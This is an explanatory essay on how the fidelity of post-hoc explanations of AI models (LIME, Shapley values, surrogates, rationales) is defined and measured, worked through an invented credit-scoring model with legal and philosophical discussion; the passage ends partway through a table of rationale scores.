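# The fidelity of post-hoc explanations of AI models, and the reader's part in measuring it

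## Post-hoc explanations and the meaning of fidelity

A post-hoc explanation of an AI model describes the model's behaviour and is produced after training, separately from the model's own computation. It may be a list of the inputs that mattered most, a coloured overlay on an image, a simple rule or a paragraph of text. Its fidelity, which many researchers call "faithfulness", is how accurately it represents the model. Loan applicants, doctors, auditors and others who rely on such explanations usually cannot check them against the model, so it matters how researchers measure fidelity and what else their measurements capture.

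### Trained models and the demand for explanations

A trained model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. A decision rule often then acts on the output, as when a spam filter discards a message once the model's confidence passes a threshold. To train the model, a learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs fit a large set of examples, each pairing an input with an output. The function can then give answers for new inputs, but training doesn't require it to reach them for the right reasons. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of an image collection in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on it might label every orange object a basketball and still do well on held-out images from the same collection.

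People want explanations for different reasons. An engineer may want to find a misleading cue like the basketball. Someone refused a loan may want to strengthen the next application or contest a false premise. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) groups the needs of people affected by automated decisions under three aims: understanding a decision, contesting it and altering future ones.

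In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send a notice giving the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) describe this notice in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The requirement dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the official interpretation of the rules requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The federal consumer-finance regulator confirmed in 2022 that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the statutory duty and the official interpretation still stand.

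Some models need no separate explanation because a person can inspect them directly. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* calls the strictest version of this "simulatability", meaning that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Short decision trees and linear formulas with few terms meet this standard. Size matters as well as model type, since a very deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for building inspectable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that someone still has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that weights some words more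 heavily than others. Some researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that reading.

### An invented credit model

The following model is invented, and small enough to check by hand. It has three yes/no features, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: *a* (missed payment), *b* (high card balance) and *c* (high loan balance). The score is

score = max(*b*, *c*) × (3 + 4*a*)

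and the lender denies credit when the score is above 5. The term max(*b*, *c*) equals 1 if at least one balance is high. An applicant with no high balance therefore scores 0, whatever the payment record. At least one high balance without a missed payment gives 3, and at least one high balance with a missed payment gives 7. The applicant in this example has all three features, scores 7 and receives a denial.

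This model is useful because it is simple enough to understand without a post-hoc explanation, so anyone can compare an explanation of it with the model itself.

### Forms of explanation

A feature attribution scores each input feature by its influence on an output. For an image, the features may be pixels or patches, and the scores are usually shown as a heatmap.

A rationale is a selected part of the input, offered as the basis of the output. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, looked for pieces of text that were short, coherent and sufficient for the same prediction. In their system, one component picks the fragments and another makes the prediction from them, so the rationale is part of how the system works. Rationales are post-hoc only when a method picks them for a model that already exists, as *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by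 Input Mask Optimization* (2025) does. For the denied applicant, {*a*, *b*} would serve as a rationale, because the score is still 7 when those two features are kept and *c* is set to zero. {*a*, *c*} would also serve, so a rationale need not be unique.

A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to imitate the outputs of the model under study. It can be global, covering all inputs, or local, covering only inputs close to the case at hand. "Deny if there is a missed payment and at least one high balance" is a global surrogate that reproduces the lender's decisions perfectly.

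A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. If the applicant had missed no payments, the score would have been 3 and the lender would have approved the application. Wachter and colleagues applied the idea to a model of diabetes risk. In one of their explanations, the patient's risk score would have been 0.51 if their insulin reading had been 154.3. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) cite this example in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* and consider this form of explanation close to how clinicians already talk to patients.

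These forms overlap. The method in the next part fits a surrogate and then presents the surrogate's coefficients as a feature attribution.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method works on any model, because it only sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs.

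1. Describe the input in terms a person can follow, as a row of ones and zeros. For text, each entry marks whether a word is present. For an image, each marks whether a patch of similar pixels is visible or greyed out.
2. Make many altered copies of the input by switching some entries off.
3. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
5. Fit a linear formula with at most *K* terms to these weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

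LIME fits the simple model *g* that minimises a loss plus a penalty Ω(*g*) for complexity. The loss is Σ π(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))², where *f* is the model being explained, *z* is an altered copy of the input, *z*′ is the row of ones and zeros that represents that copy, and π(*z*) is its weight. The weight falls with the copy's distance *D* from the input as exp(−*D*²/σ²), and the user sets the width σ.

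The credit model has only eight possible inputs, so there is no need to sample. Let the actual applicant have weight 1, and let the weight halve with each feature switched off, which is one permitted setting of the formula above. With all three terms kept, the best fit is then approximately

score ≈ 0.15 + 3.56*a* + 1.89*b* + 1.89*c*

The surrogate gives the applicant a score of 7.48, and the model gives 7. For someone with a missed payment and no high balance, the surrogate gives 3.70 and the model gives 0. The fit is better near the applicant than far away, which is the purpose of the weighting. On all eight inputs, the surrogate's score falls on the same side of 5 as the model's, so both lead to the same decision. Whether the surrogate is a good imitation depends on whether one cares about scores or decisions.

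Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may fail if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input. The vocabulary of step 1 may also be too limited. For example, a list of visible and hidden patches cannot express that a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". They also warn that fidelity near one input does not imply fidelity to the model as a whole, because a feature can matter locally but not globally, or the reverse.

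### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. For a model, the players are the features and the payout is the difference between the scores of the actual input and a reference input. The calculation starts from the reference input, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the score. These changes depend on the order of switching, so each feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

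With an all-zero reference, which scores 0, the credit model gives:

| Order of switching | *a* adds | *b* adds | *c* adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 8/3 | 13/6 | 13/6 |

The three averages sum to 7, the applicant's whole score. A missed payment adds nothing when it comes first, because the score stays at zero until at least one balance is high. The balances get equal shares because the formula treats them alike.

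The general formula for feature *i* among *n* features is

φᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of other features, and *v*(*S*) is the score with the features in *S* at their actual values and the rest at the reference. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) popularized these values under the name SHAP. They proved that, among attributions that add up feature by feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The parts must sum to the model's output for the input being explained (local accuracy). A feature missing from the input must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share must not fall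 (consistency). LIME's usual weights do not produce attributions that meet all three, and 7.48 in place of 7 is a small example of this failure. Lundberg and Lee also showed that a LIME-style regression with different weights returns the Shapley values exactly. For three features, those weights force the fit to be exact at the reference and at the applicant, and count the six inputs in between equally.

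The uniqueness holds only once someone has defined what it means for a feature to be absent. SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it averages the model's output over the possible values of the absent features. Shanklin and colleagues analyse a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that uses the profile of an approved applicant as the reference, and the factors with the largest shares become the reasons in the notice. The choice of reference can change the answer completely. If the reference is an approved applicant who scores 3 and whose only mark is a high loan balance, the missed payment now receives all 4 points of the difference, and both balances receive zero. Both calculations are correct, and their results differ because they compare the same applicant with different people.

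### Fidelity, plausibility and the model's own accuracy

Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have one without the other. Their example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then writes a sentence to accompany each of a model's outputs. Its training rewards sentences that resemble human ones, whether or not they reflect the model's reasoning. In the credit case, "your income is too low" would strike most applicants as a sensible reason, even though the model has no income feature.

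They consider the confusion dangerous where decisions carry legal weight. If a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, similarly distinguish fidelity from what they call persuasibility, and they worry that developers who pursue user satisfaction too far will produce explanations that persuade people instead of interpreting the system.

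In practice, it is easy to confuse an explanation's plausibility to people with its faithfulness to the model. Lundberg and Lee gave people short descriptions of simple scoring rules and asked them to divide the credit for a result. In one case, a sickness score was 5 with either fever or cough alone and 2 with both. The answers, from 30 people for that rule and 52 for another, agreed much better with SHAP than with rival methods. Jacovi and Goldberg list this paper among those that conflate plausibility and faithfulness. The participants knew the rules, so their answers were more than impressions. Still, the experiment directly measured agreement with how people divide credit, and a method could match their answers without describing a large model more accurately than its rivals do.

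Comprehensibility is a separate property. Markus and colleagues count an explanation as interpretable if it is unambiguous and not too complex. A full printout of a neural network's parameters would represent the network exactly but help almost nobody understand it. An explanation can also be clear but wrong or unconvincing.

An explanation's fidelity also doesn't depend on the quality of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation looked absurd because the model relied on irrelevant words, and a more plausible explanation would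 have hidden this fault. As *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues, an accurate report of what a model relies on cannot settle whether that feature belongs to the phenomenon the model describes. If an explanation attributes a large share of a predicted default risk to missed payments, that is not evidence that missed payments lead to default.

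### Behaviour and mechanism, truth and completeness

Researchers use two definitions of fidelity. Shanklin and colleagues require an explanation to represent the model's *behaviour* for a particular input accurately, while Jacovi and Goldberg require it to represent the model's *reasoning process* accurately. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make the difference explicit in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Behavioural fidelity is agreement between what the explanation implies about the model's outputs and the actual outputs. Mechanistic fidelity, which they call explanatory faithfulness, is agreement with the steps by which the model computes those outputs. On their definition, an explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer of a network closely match the network's actual values over some stated range of inputs.

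Suppose a second lender replaces max(*b*, *c*) with *b* + *c* − *bc*. For yes/no features the two expressions are always equal, so the models return the same score for every applicant. The explanation "The model takes the larger of the two balance flags and multiplies it by a number that depends on missed payments" has full behavioural fidelity to both models but mechanistic fidelity only to the first, and no experiment on inputs and outputs could reveal the difference. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that post-hoc methods typically aim at behavioural fidelity. LIME and Shapley values do, since they use only the model's outputs. That may be enough for a loan applicant who wants to know what would change the decision. An engineer who wants to know how the model will act on unfamiliar inputs has more reason to ask about mechanism.

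An explanation's truth is separate from its completeness. Markus and colleagues divide fidelity into soundness, meaning that the explanation is true of the model, and completeness, meaning that it contains enough information to compute the output from the input. It helps to define completeness more broadly, as how much of the model's behaviour or mechanism an explanation covers. "Without the missed payment, this applicant would have been approved" is true but covers very little, while the LIME formula covers all eight inputs but gets the scores slightly or badly wrong. Gauderis and colleagues note that interpretations are partial in practice. Other authors use "completeness" for fidelity as a whole, or for the property that attributions sum to the change in output.

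### From the model to a test score

*A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) sorts the criteria from fifteen surveys into eleven groups, each attached to the model, the explanation or the user. Fidelity is attached to the explanation, while satisfaction and "appropriate trust" are attached to the user. Appropriate trust is the ability to tell a model's correct predictions from its errors and to act on the difference. The meta-survey found no agreed threshold for an acceptable level of any of these criteria.

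Researchers test fidelity in several ways. A perturbation test changes parts of the input and compares the model's response with what the explanation implies. The comparison uses a formula and needs no human judgement, but someone must first read the explanation as making a claim, meaning a definite statement about the model. In forward simulation, a reader, who may be a person or a language model, sees the input and the explanation and predicts the output of the model being explained. Experimenters who built the model or the data themselves may also be able to compare the method's result with a ground-truth explanation, one they know in advance to be correct.

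Forward simulation comes at the end of a sequence of steps, as the credit example shows. The model computes a score of 7. The explanation's content is three numbers, 8/3, 13/6 and 13/6, and its display, the form in which a reader sees it, might be a bar chart with the longest bar for the missed payment. A reader concludes from the chart that a missed payment is enough for a denial. She then predicts "denied" for an applicant with a missed payment and no high balance, but the model gives that applicant a score of 0, so her prediction is wrong and her test score drops. The test therefore reflects the model, the content of the explanation, its display and the reader's belief.

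## Why complete fidelity leads back to the model itself

### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against post-hoc explanation on the ground that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model. She treats an explanation as a second, simpler model meant to reproduce most of what a black box does, and a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. If the explanation matched everything the black box computes, nobody would need the black box, and it would have been interpretable all along. She concludes that "Explanations must be wrong" for a model that really is too complicated to follow.

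The credit model is small enough to show this. LIME gives most weight to inputs close to one applicant, but a surrogate meant to cover the whole model should count all eight inputs equally. The simplest such surrogate is additive and has four coefficients, a constant and one for each feature. Richer ones add products such as *bc*, which equals 1 only when both balances are high. For each set of terms, least squares finds the coefficients that bring the surrogate's scores closest to the model's.

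| *a*, *b*, *c* | Model | Additive | With *bc* | All pairs | All products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 4.75 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 7 | 5.25 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 7 | 5.25 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 7.75 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7 |
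| Coefficients | | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| R² | | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

R² is the share of the variation in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces. It equals 1 − Σ(*f* − *g*)² / Σ(*f* − 3.75)², where *f* is the model's score, *g* is the surrogate's and 3.75 is the model's average score. The additive surrogate is −0.25 + 3*a* + 2.5*b* + 2.5*c*. Its squared errors sum to 18.5 and the total variation is 61.5, so R² is 0.70.

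With all eight coefficients, the fit is exact:

score = 3*b* + 3*c* + 4*ab* + 4*ac* − 3*bc* − 4*abc*

The constant and the coefficient of *a* alone are both zero. The eight coefficients determine the eight scores, and vice versa, so this surrogate is the model's table of outputs in another notation. With 30 yes/no features, the same method would need more than a billion coefficients.

Rudin's worry about surrogates without complete fidelity is practical. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and people who cannot tell which tenth have little reason to trust any of them. But how much a shortfall matters depends on what is being measured. The surrogate with the *bc* term has an R² of 0.90 and gets no score exactly right, yet both it and the additive surrogate put all eight applicants on the correct side of 5. Someone who cares only about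 decisions can therefore get complete behavioural fidelity with four coefficients, while someone who cares about scores needs all eight, at least in this vocabulary.

### The same scores from a different computation

The surrogate needs eight coefficients because it is built out of products, so "at least one balance is high" has to be written as *b* + *c* − *bc*. If the surrogate may also take the larger of two numbers, it can be written as max(*b*, *c*) × (3 + 4*a*), which is shorter than the table and exact for every input.

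That is unsurprising while the formula is the model. But suppose another lender uses a small neural network that computes

score = 3R(*b* + *c*) − 3R(*b* + *c* − 1) + 4R(2*a* + *b* + *c* − 2) − 4R(2*a* + *b* + *c* − 3)

where R leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each R is one unit of the network. Written out in the usual way, with every possible connection included, the network has 21 adjustable numbers. For the denied applicant the four units hold 2, 1, 2 and 1, and the output is 6 − 3 + 8 − 4 = 7. The network's scores match the formula's for the other seven inputs too. Yet no unit takes the larger of the two balances, and nothing in the network multiplies a balance by 3 + 4*a*.

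The short formula is simpler than this network and reproduces its every output, so Rudin's conclusion would be false if fidelity concerned outputs alone. She clearly means more than that, because she discusses a surrogate that matches a model's predictions while using different features. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again depend on age and criminal history and do not take race as an input. Race is correlated with both, so a surrogate based on race could imitate such a model fairly well and still misdescribe what it computes. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

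So her standard is mechanistic, and the argument works for complete mechanistic fidelity. An account that described every step of the network correctly would have to include the four units and their weights, and would therefore reproduce the network itself.

Her practical advice also holds in the behavioural case. A lender who had the short formula could use it instead of the network. But the formula is hard to find and hard to verify. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs by Bassan and colleagues and by Adolfi and colleagues that many tasks of this kind are NP-hard or worse, meaning that no known method solves all cases in a practical time. Checking a formula is easy with eight inputs, but with a billion, one that matched the network on every input tried could still fail on the next.

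### What counts as the implementation

How much a complete account of the mechanism must contain depends on what one counts as part of the model. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) notes that some philosophers use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels to divide the opacity of AI systems into functional, algorithmic and implementation opacity. For software, it helps to split the implementation level into the weights and the running code.

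The function is the table of inputs and outputs, which the short formula and the network share. The algorithm is the sequence of steps, which differs between them. The weights are the particular numbers in the network. Doubling one unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight changes the weights but no output, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it changes the algorithm. The running code includes the rounding of numbers and the program that classifies a balance as "high".

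Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness by comparing an explanation's intermediate values with the network's own. By this definition, a faithful explanation must do more than compute the same function as the network, but it need not reproduce the running code. The short formula is not a faithful explanation of the network because it has no intermediate values to compare with the network's 2, 1, 2 and 1.

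Even a perfect copy of the weights may not reveal the reason for a decision. Rudin points out that COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which people enter from a survey. If they mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the surveys will contain at least one error. A defendant whose score is wrong because of such an error might learn nothing useful from the model's internals.

### True claims that cover little

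Suppose the lender also records a fourth feature, *d*, for whether the applicant has a landline telephone, and the model receives *d* but ignores it. "Feature *d* is never used" is then wholly true. Rudin's argument doesn't apply to this claim, because the claim is not a second model. It implies no score for anyone, so it cannot imply a wrong one. A slightly broader claim, "Every applicant with a missed payment and at least one high balance scores 7", covers three of the eight combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*, and is exact for all three. Rudin's "must be wrong" therefore conflates two faults, being false and being incomplete, and only an explanation meant to imitate the whole model must have one or the other.

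Narrow claims can still be ambiguous. "Never used" could mean that changing *d* never changes the score, which anyone can check by comparing eight pairs of inputs. It could also mean that no step of the computation takes *d* as an input. If a network added *d* in one place and subtracted it in another, only the first meaning might be true.

A true explanation can also cover too little to be useful. It need not be complete, but it does have to answer the question someone is asking. Rudin shows heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, made to explain two possible labels, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". They look essentially the same. Each may correctly mark the part of the picture the network uses, but neither shows what the network does with it, so neither explains why one label should score higher than the other.

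### Rao's theorem

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) appears to prove Rudin's claim mathematically. Rao treats an AI system as a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function *g* with the same inputs and the same kind of output. Rao measures a function's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity *K*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes the function for every input. Rao's "complexity gap theorem" states that if *K*(*g*) is smaller than *K*(*f*) by more than a fixed constant, then *g* and *f* differ on at least one input.

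To prove this, suppose *g* matched *f* on every input. The shortest program for *g* would then also compute *f*, so *K*(*f*) could not be larger than *K*(*g*), which contradicts the assumption. The proof is valid, but the result follows almost directly from the definition. Kolmogorov complexity is a property of a function, however it is written, so two functions that agree on every input have the same complexity, and the theorem only restates that functions with different complexities are different functions.

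It also leaves open how large the disagreement is. Rao's next theorem gives a lower bound on the worst error of an explanation that is too simple: the smallest possible distance between one of the model's outputs and any other permitted output. If the credit model and its explanations may return only 0, 3 or 7, the bound is 3. If they may return any real number, the bound is zero, because two real numbers can be arbitrarily close. The bound doesn't grow in either case as the model becomes more complex. It also doesn't limit how often the error occurs, so an explanation that was wrong about one applicant in a billion would satisfy it.

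This matters because Rao argues that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error. The proof relies on the error becoming non-negligible as the model's complexity grows beyond human limits, but the bound Rao cites has no term for complexity.

Two of Rao's other results would give more information about the size of the error, but they don't hold as stated. One concerns a random yes/no function of *n* yes/no inputs, whose full table has 2ⁿ answers. Rao claims that, with high probability, every program even slightly shorter than the table is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. But a program can store the first 60% of the answers and, for the rest, always give whichever answer is more common among them. This program is much shorter than the table and wrong on at most 20% of the inputs. Rao's calculation does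 work for programs up to about 18% of the table's length, so it still supports the weaker result that a function with no pattern has no short and accurate explanation. But a model that does well on new data has found some pattern, so it is not a random function.

The other result concerns functions whose steepness stays below some limit *L*. Rao claims that for any such function, an explanation of a given length must have at least a certain error, and that this error shrinks more slowly as the explanation gets longer if the function has more inputs. A function that always returns 5 is a counterexample, since it is never steeper than *L* and a tiny program computes it with no error. Rao mistakes the most that a function could vary for the amount that it does vary. The claim would be defensible if it covered only the hardest functions of this kind.

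A more basic problem with applying this to real models is that the shortest-program length can be much smaller than the deployed model. If a lender trained a network with a million weights and it happened to compute exactly the credit score, the network's Kolmogorov complexity would still be that of the one-line formula. The theorem would not rule out the formula being perfectly accurate, because Rao's measure would count it as no simpler than the network, even though replacing a million weights with one line is the kind of simplification people hope an explanation will provide.

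Program length also does not measure how hard something is to understand. Rao equates it with the cognitive resources that understanding requires, but gives no argument for this. A few lines of code can generate digits in which nobody would see a pattern, and a telephone directory is easy to use despite being very long. Some loan applicants would find the eight-row table easier than the formula because it requires no arithmetic. Rao acknowledges that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a regulator could not use it directly to check whether a demand for explanation was feasible.

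One of Rao's lemmas is sound and useful. It shows that, for explanations of a given length, the largest error of the best explanation for one input's neighbourhood is no greater than that of the best explanation for the whole model. But fidelity is easy to achieve if the neighbourhood contains only the denied applicant, since "the score is 7" is then perfectly faithful even though it explains nothing.

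### Why handing over the model does not explain it

If complete mechanistic fidelity requires the implementation, a lender could in principle achieve it by publishing the implementation. Most such disclosures would fail the simulatability test in Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which a network with four units passes but one with a million weights does not. Even passing the test doesn't guarantee understanding. Someone could work through 6 − 3 + 8 − 4 for the denied applicant, correctly get 7, and never notice that a second high balance makes no difference.

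Fleisher observes that the programmers of a deep neural network know how its units work, how they are connected and which algorithm trained them. They may still not know why the network behaves as it does or why it is reliable.

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with the same gap in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), when it considered what a company must tell a person it has scored automatically. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company, had automatically scored the customer as a poor credit risk. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had failed to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the EU's data protection regulation, the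 GDPR, requires. Another Austrian court, asked to enforce that finding, then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

According to the SAFE Finance Blog, an expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose exactly how the model turned its input features into the score, along with the value of each feature for this customer. The Court of Justice instead required the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Merely handing over an algorithm does not meet this requirement, because an algorithm is not concise and intelligible enough. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that a complex mathematical formula or a detailed account of the steps does not meet it either. Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic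 transparency and secret protection* quotes paragraph 60 of the judgment, under which a company should find simple ways to convey its reasons or criteria and need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm.

The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. That would be a counterfactual explanation, a narrow claim of the kind described above. The ruling still requires accuracy, since the description must be of the procedure "actually applied", so a surrogate that reached similar scores from different features would seem a poor candidate, although the press release does not discuss surrogates. Because the Court's objection concerns conciseness and intelligibility, a formula as short as the credit model's might be more acceptable than most.

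### When idealisation becomes misrepresentation

Defenders of post-hoc explanation accept that many explanations are partly false but deny that this disqualifies them. Fleisher responds to what he calls the "rationalization objection", that methods such as LIME only rationalise a model's outputs because the surrogate works by a different algorithm and sometimes makes different predictions. He replies that scientists learn from models with both of these features. For example, real gas molecules have size and attract one another, but a model that treats them as points with no attraction still helps people understand how pressure depends on temperature. If a surrogate is a similarly idealised model of a trained network, it can provide understanding without perfect fidelity or a similar algorithm.

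Oh, much like Rudin, describes a dilemma in which a completely accurate explanation would be as opaque as the model and a simplified one would be partly false. Oh proposes "bounded factivity", or truth within known limits, which allows people to use a simplification if they know where and how it departs from the truth. Oh admits that this idea does not yet have measurable criteria.

The physicist's case meets this condition, since physicists know that the simple gas model is inaccurate at high pressure and low temperature. Someone given a surrogate's explanation of a large network usually doesn't know where the surrogate is wrong, and so can't allow for its errors. Rudin's point about the untrustworthy tenth therefore still applies here, whether or not explanations "must" be wrong.

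Oh also argues that inherently interpretable models are in the same position, because they too are simplifications, though of the world. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a simple scoring rule decides the applicant's case even if it describes borrowers badly. She wants to know how her case is decided, and she can learn that exactly from the rule, whereas an approximation to the rule may be wrong about it.

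Oh's main example shows why an explanation's fidelity can matter less in science. Klein and colleagues trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes from images of pancreatic tissue and used explanation methods to see what the models relied on. The results suggested that clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes. The researchers then measured the distances and tested the difference statistically, allowing for age, sex and body mass. The finding then rested on measurements of the tissue, so even an explanation that misdescribed the model could have led to a correct discovery. A loan applicant has no such independent measurement to rely on, because her question is about the model itself.

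Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, rest more of their case on usefulness. They cite a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists whose AI system provided heatmaps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions than those whose system gave no explanation. They add that people rely on human experts even though experts also give reasons that differ from the process behind their judgments. These points are a fair reply to the view that unfaithful explanations are worthless. They do not show that the heatmaps were faithful, since the heatmaps may have helped just by drawing the radiologists' eyes to the right part of the scan.

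An example in a footnote to the same paper helps show where idealisation turns into misrepresentation. A manager rejects a proposal and blames the budget, but is really worried about how the change would affect their own job. Lack of money may be a good reason to say no, but it is a bad guide to action because finding the money would not change the manager's answer.

The same test applies to the additive surrogate for the credit model. If the denied applicant wants to know which changes would get her approved, the surrogate serves her well because it gives the right decision for all eight inputs. It wrongly represents the model as adding up points, but that does no harm here. Now suppose the lender also sets interest rates by the score, and she wants to know whether paying off the loan would lower her rate. The surrogate predicts that her score would fall from 7.75 to 5.25. The model's score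 would stay at 7 because her card balance is still high, so her rate would not change. Whether the surrogate idealises or misrepresents the model therefore depends on what she uses it for.

Rudin suggests calling such formulas "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Those names don't imply that the model adds up points, but an applicant could still draw the same wrong conclusion about her loan from a trend. It would help her more to know that the surrogate can be off by up to 2.75 points, and that it misjudges the effect of paying off one balance while the other stays high. With eight inputs, a lender can find these errors by checking each row of the table. For a larger model, someone has to estimate them from a sample of inputs.

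## Fidelity scores computed without human readers

Many fidelity scores can be computed from just a model and an explanation, and most of these come from perturbation tests. The credit model is small enough to calculate each score by hand. Which of two explanations comes out better often depends on the score.

### Agreement between a surrogate and its model

For a surrogate, the simplest score is how closely its outputs match the model's. *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (2023) notes that researchers mainly use "fidelity" in this sense. Over *N* inputs, one can count matching decisions or average the gap between scores:

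agreement = (number of inputs on which *f* and *g* lead to the same decision) / *N*

mean error = Σ |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| / *N*

Here *f* is the model and *g* the surrogate. In work where a simple "student" model imitates a complex "teacher", Yang and colleagues found a looser practice of comparing how well the two perform. This is weak evidence of fidelity, because two models that are each right 90% of the time could be wrong on different cases and so disagree 20% of the time.

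The additive surrogate from the previous section has 100% agreement with the model over the eight inputs and a mean error of 1.31 points. That agreement depends on where the lender sets the cutoff. The model returns only 0, 3 or 7, so moving the cutoff from 5 to 4.5 would change none of its decisions. But the surrogate gives 4.75 to an applicant with two high balances and no missed payment, so at the lower cutoff it would wrongly deny her, and agreement would fall to 87.5%.

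An overall figure can also hide differences between groups. With the cutoff at 4.5, the surrogate agrees with the model on every applicant who has missed a payment, but on only three in four of those who have not. Yet its mean error is larger for applicants who have missed a payment, at 1.75 points compared with 0.88 for the others. An auditor who suspects that explanations serve one group worse than another therefore has to measure fidelity within each group, and the choice between comparing scores and comparing decisions can determine which group has the lower fidelity.

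### Removing a rationale or keeping only the rationale

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for rationales in language tasks, introduced two scores that many later papers use. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, and let *R* be the rationale.

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*R* alone)

An explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words that mattered should make the model less confident. It should also have low sufficiency, because those words alone should keep the model about as confident as before. For the denied applicant, the credit score can replace the probability, and removing a feature means setting it to zero.

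| Rationale | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| *b* | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| *a*, *b* | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| *b*, *c* | 0 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
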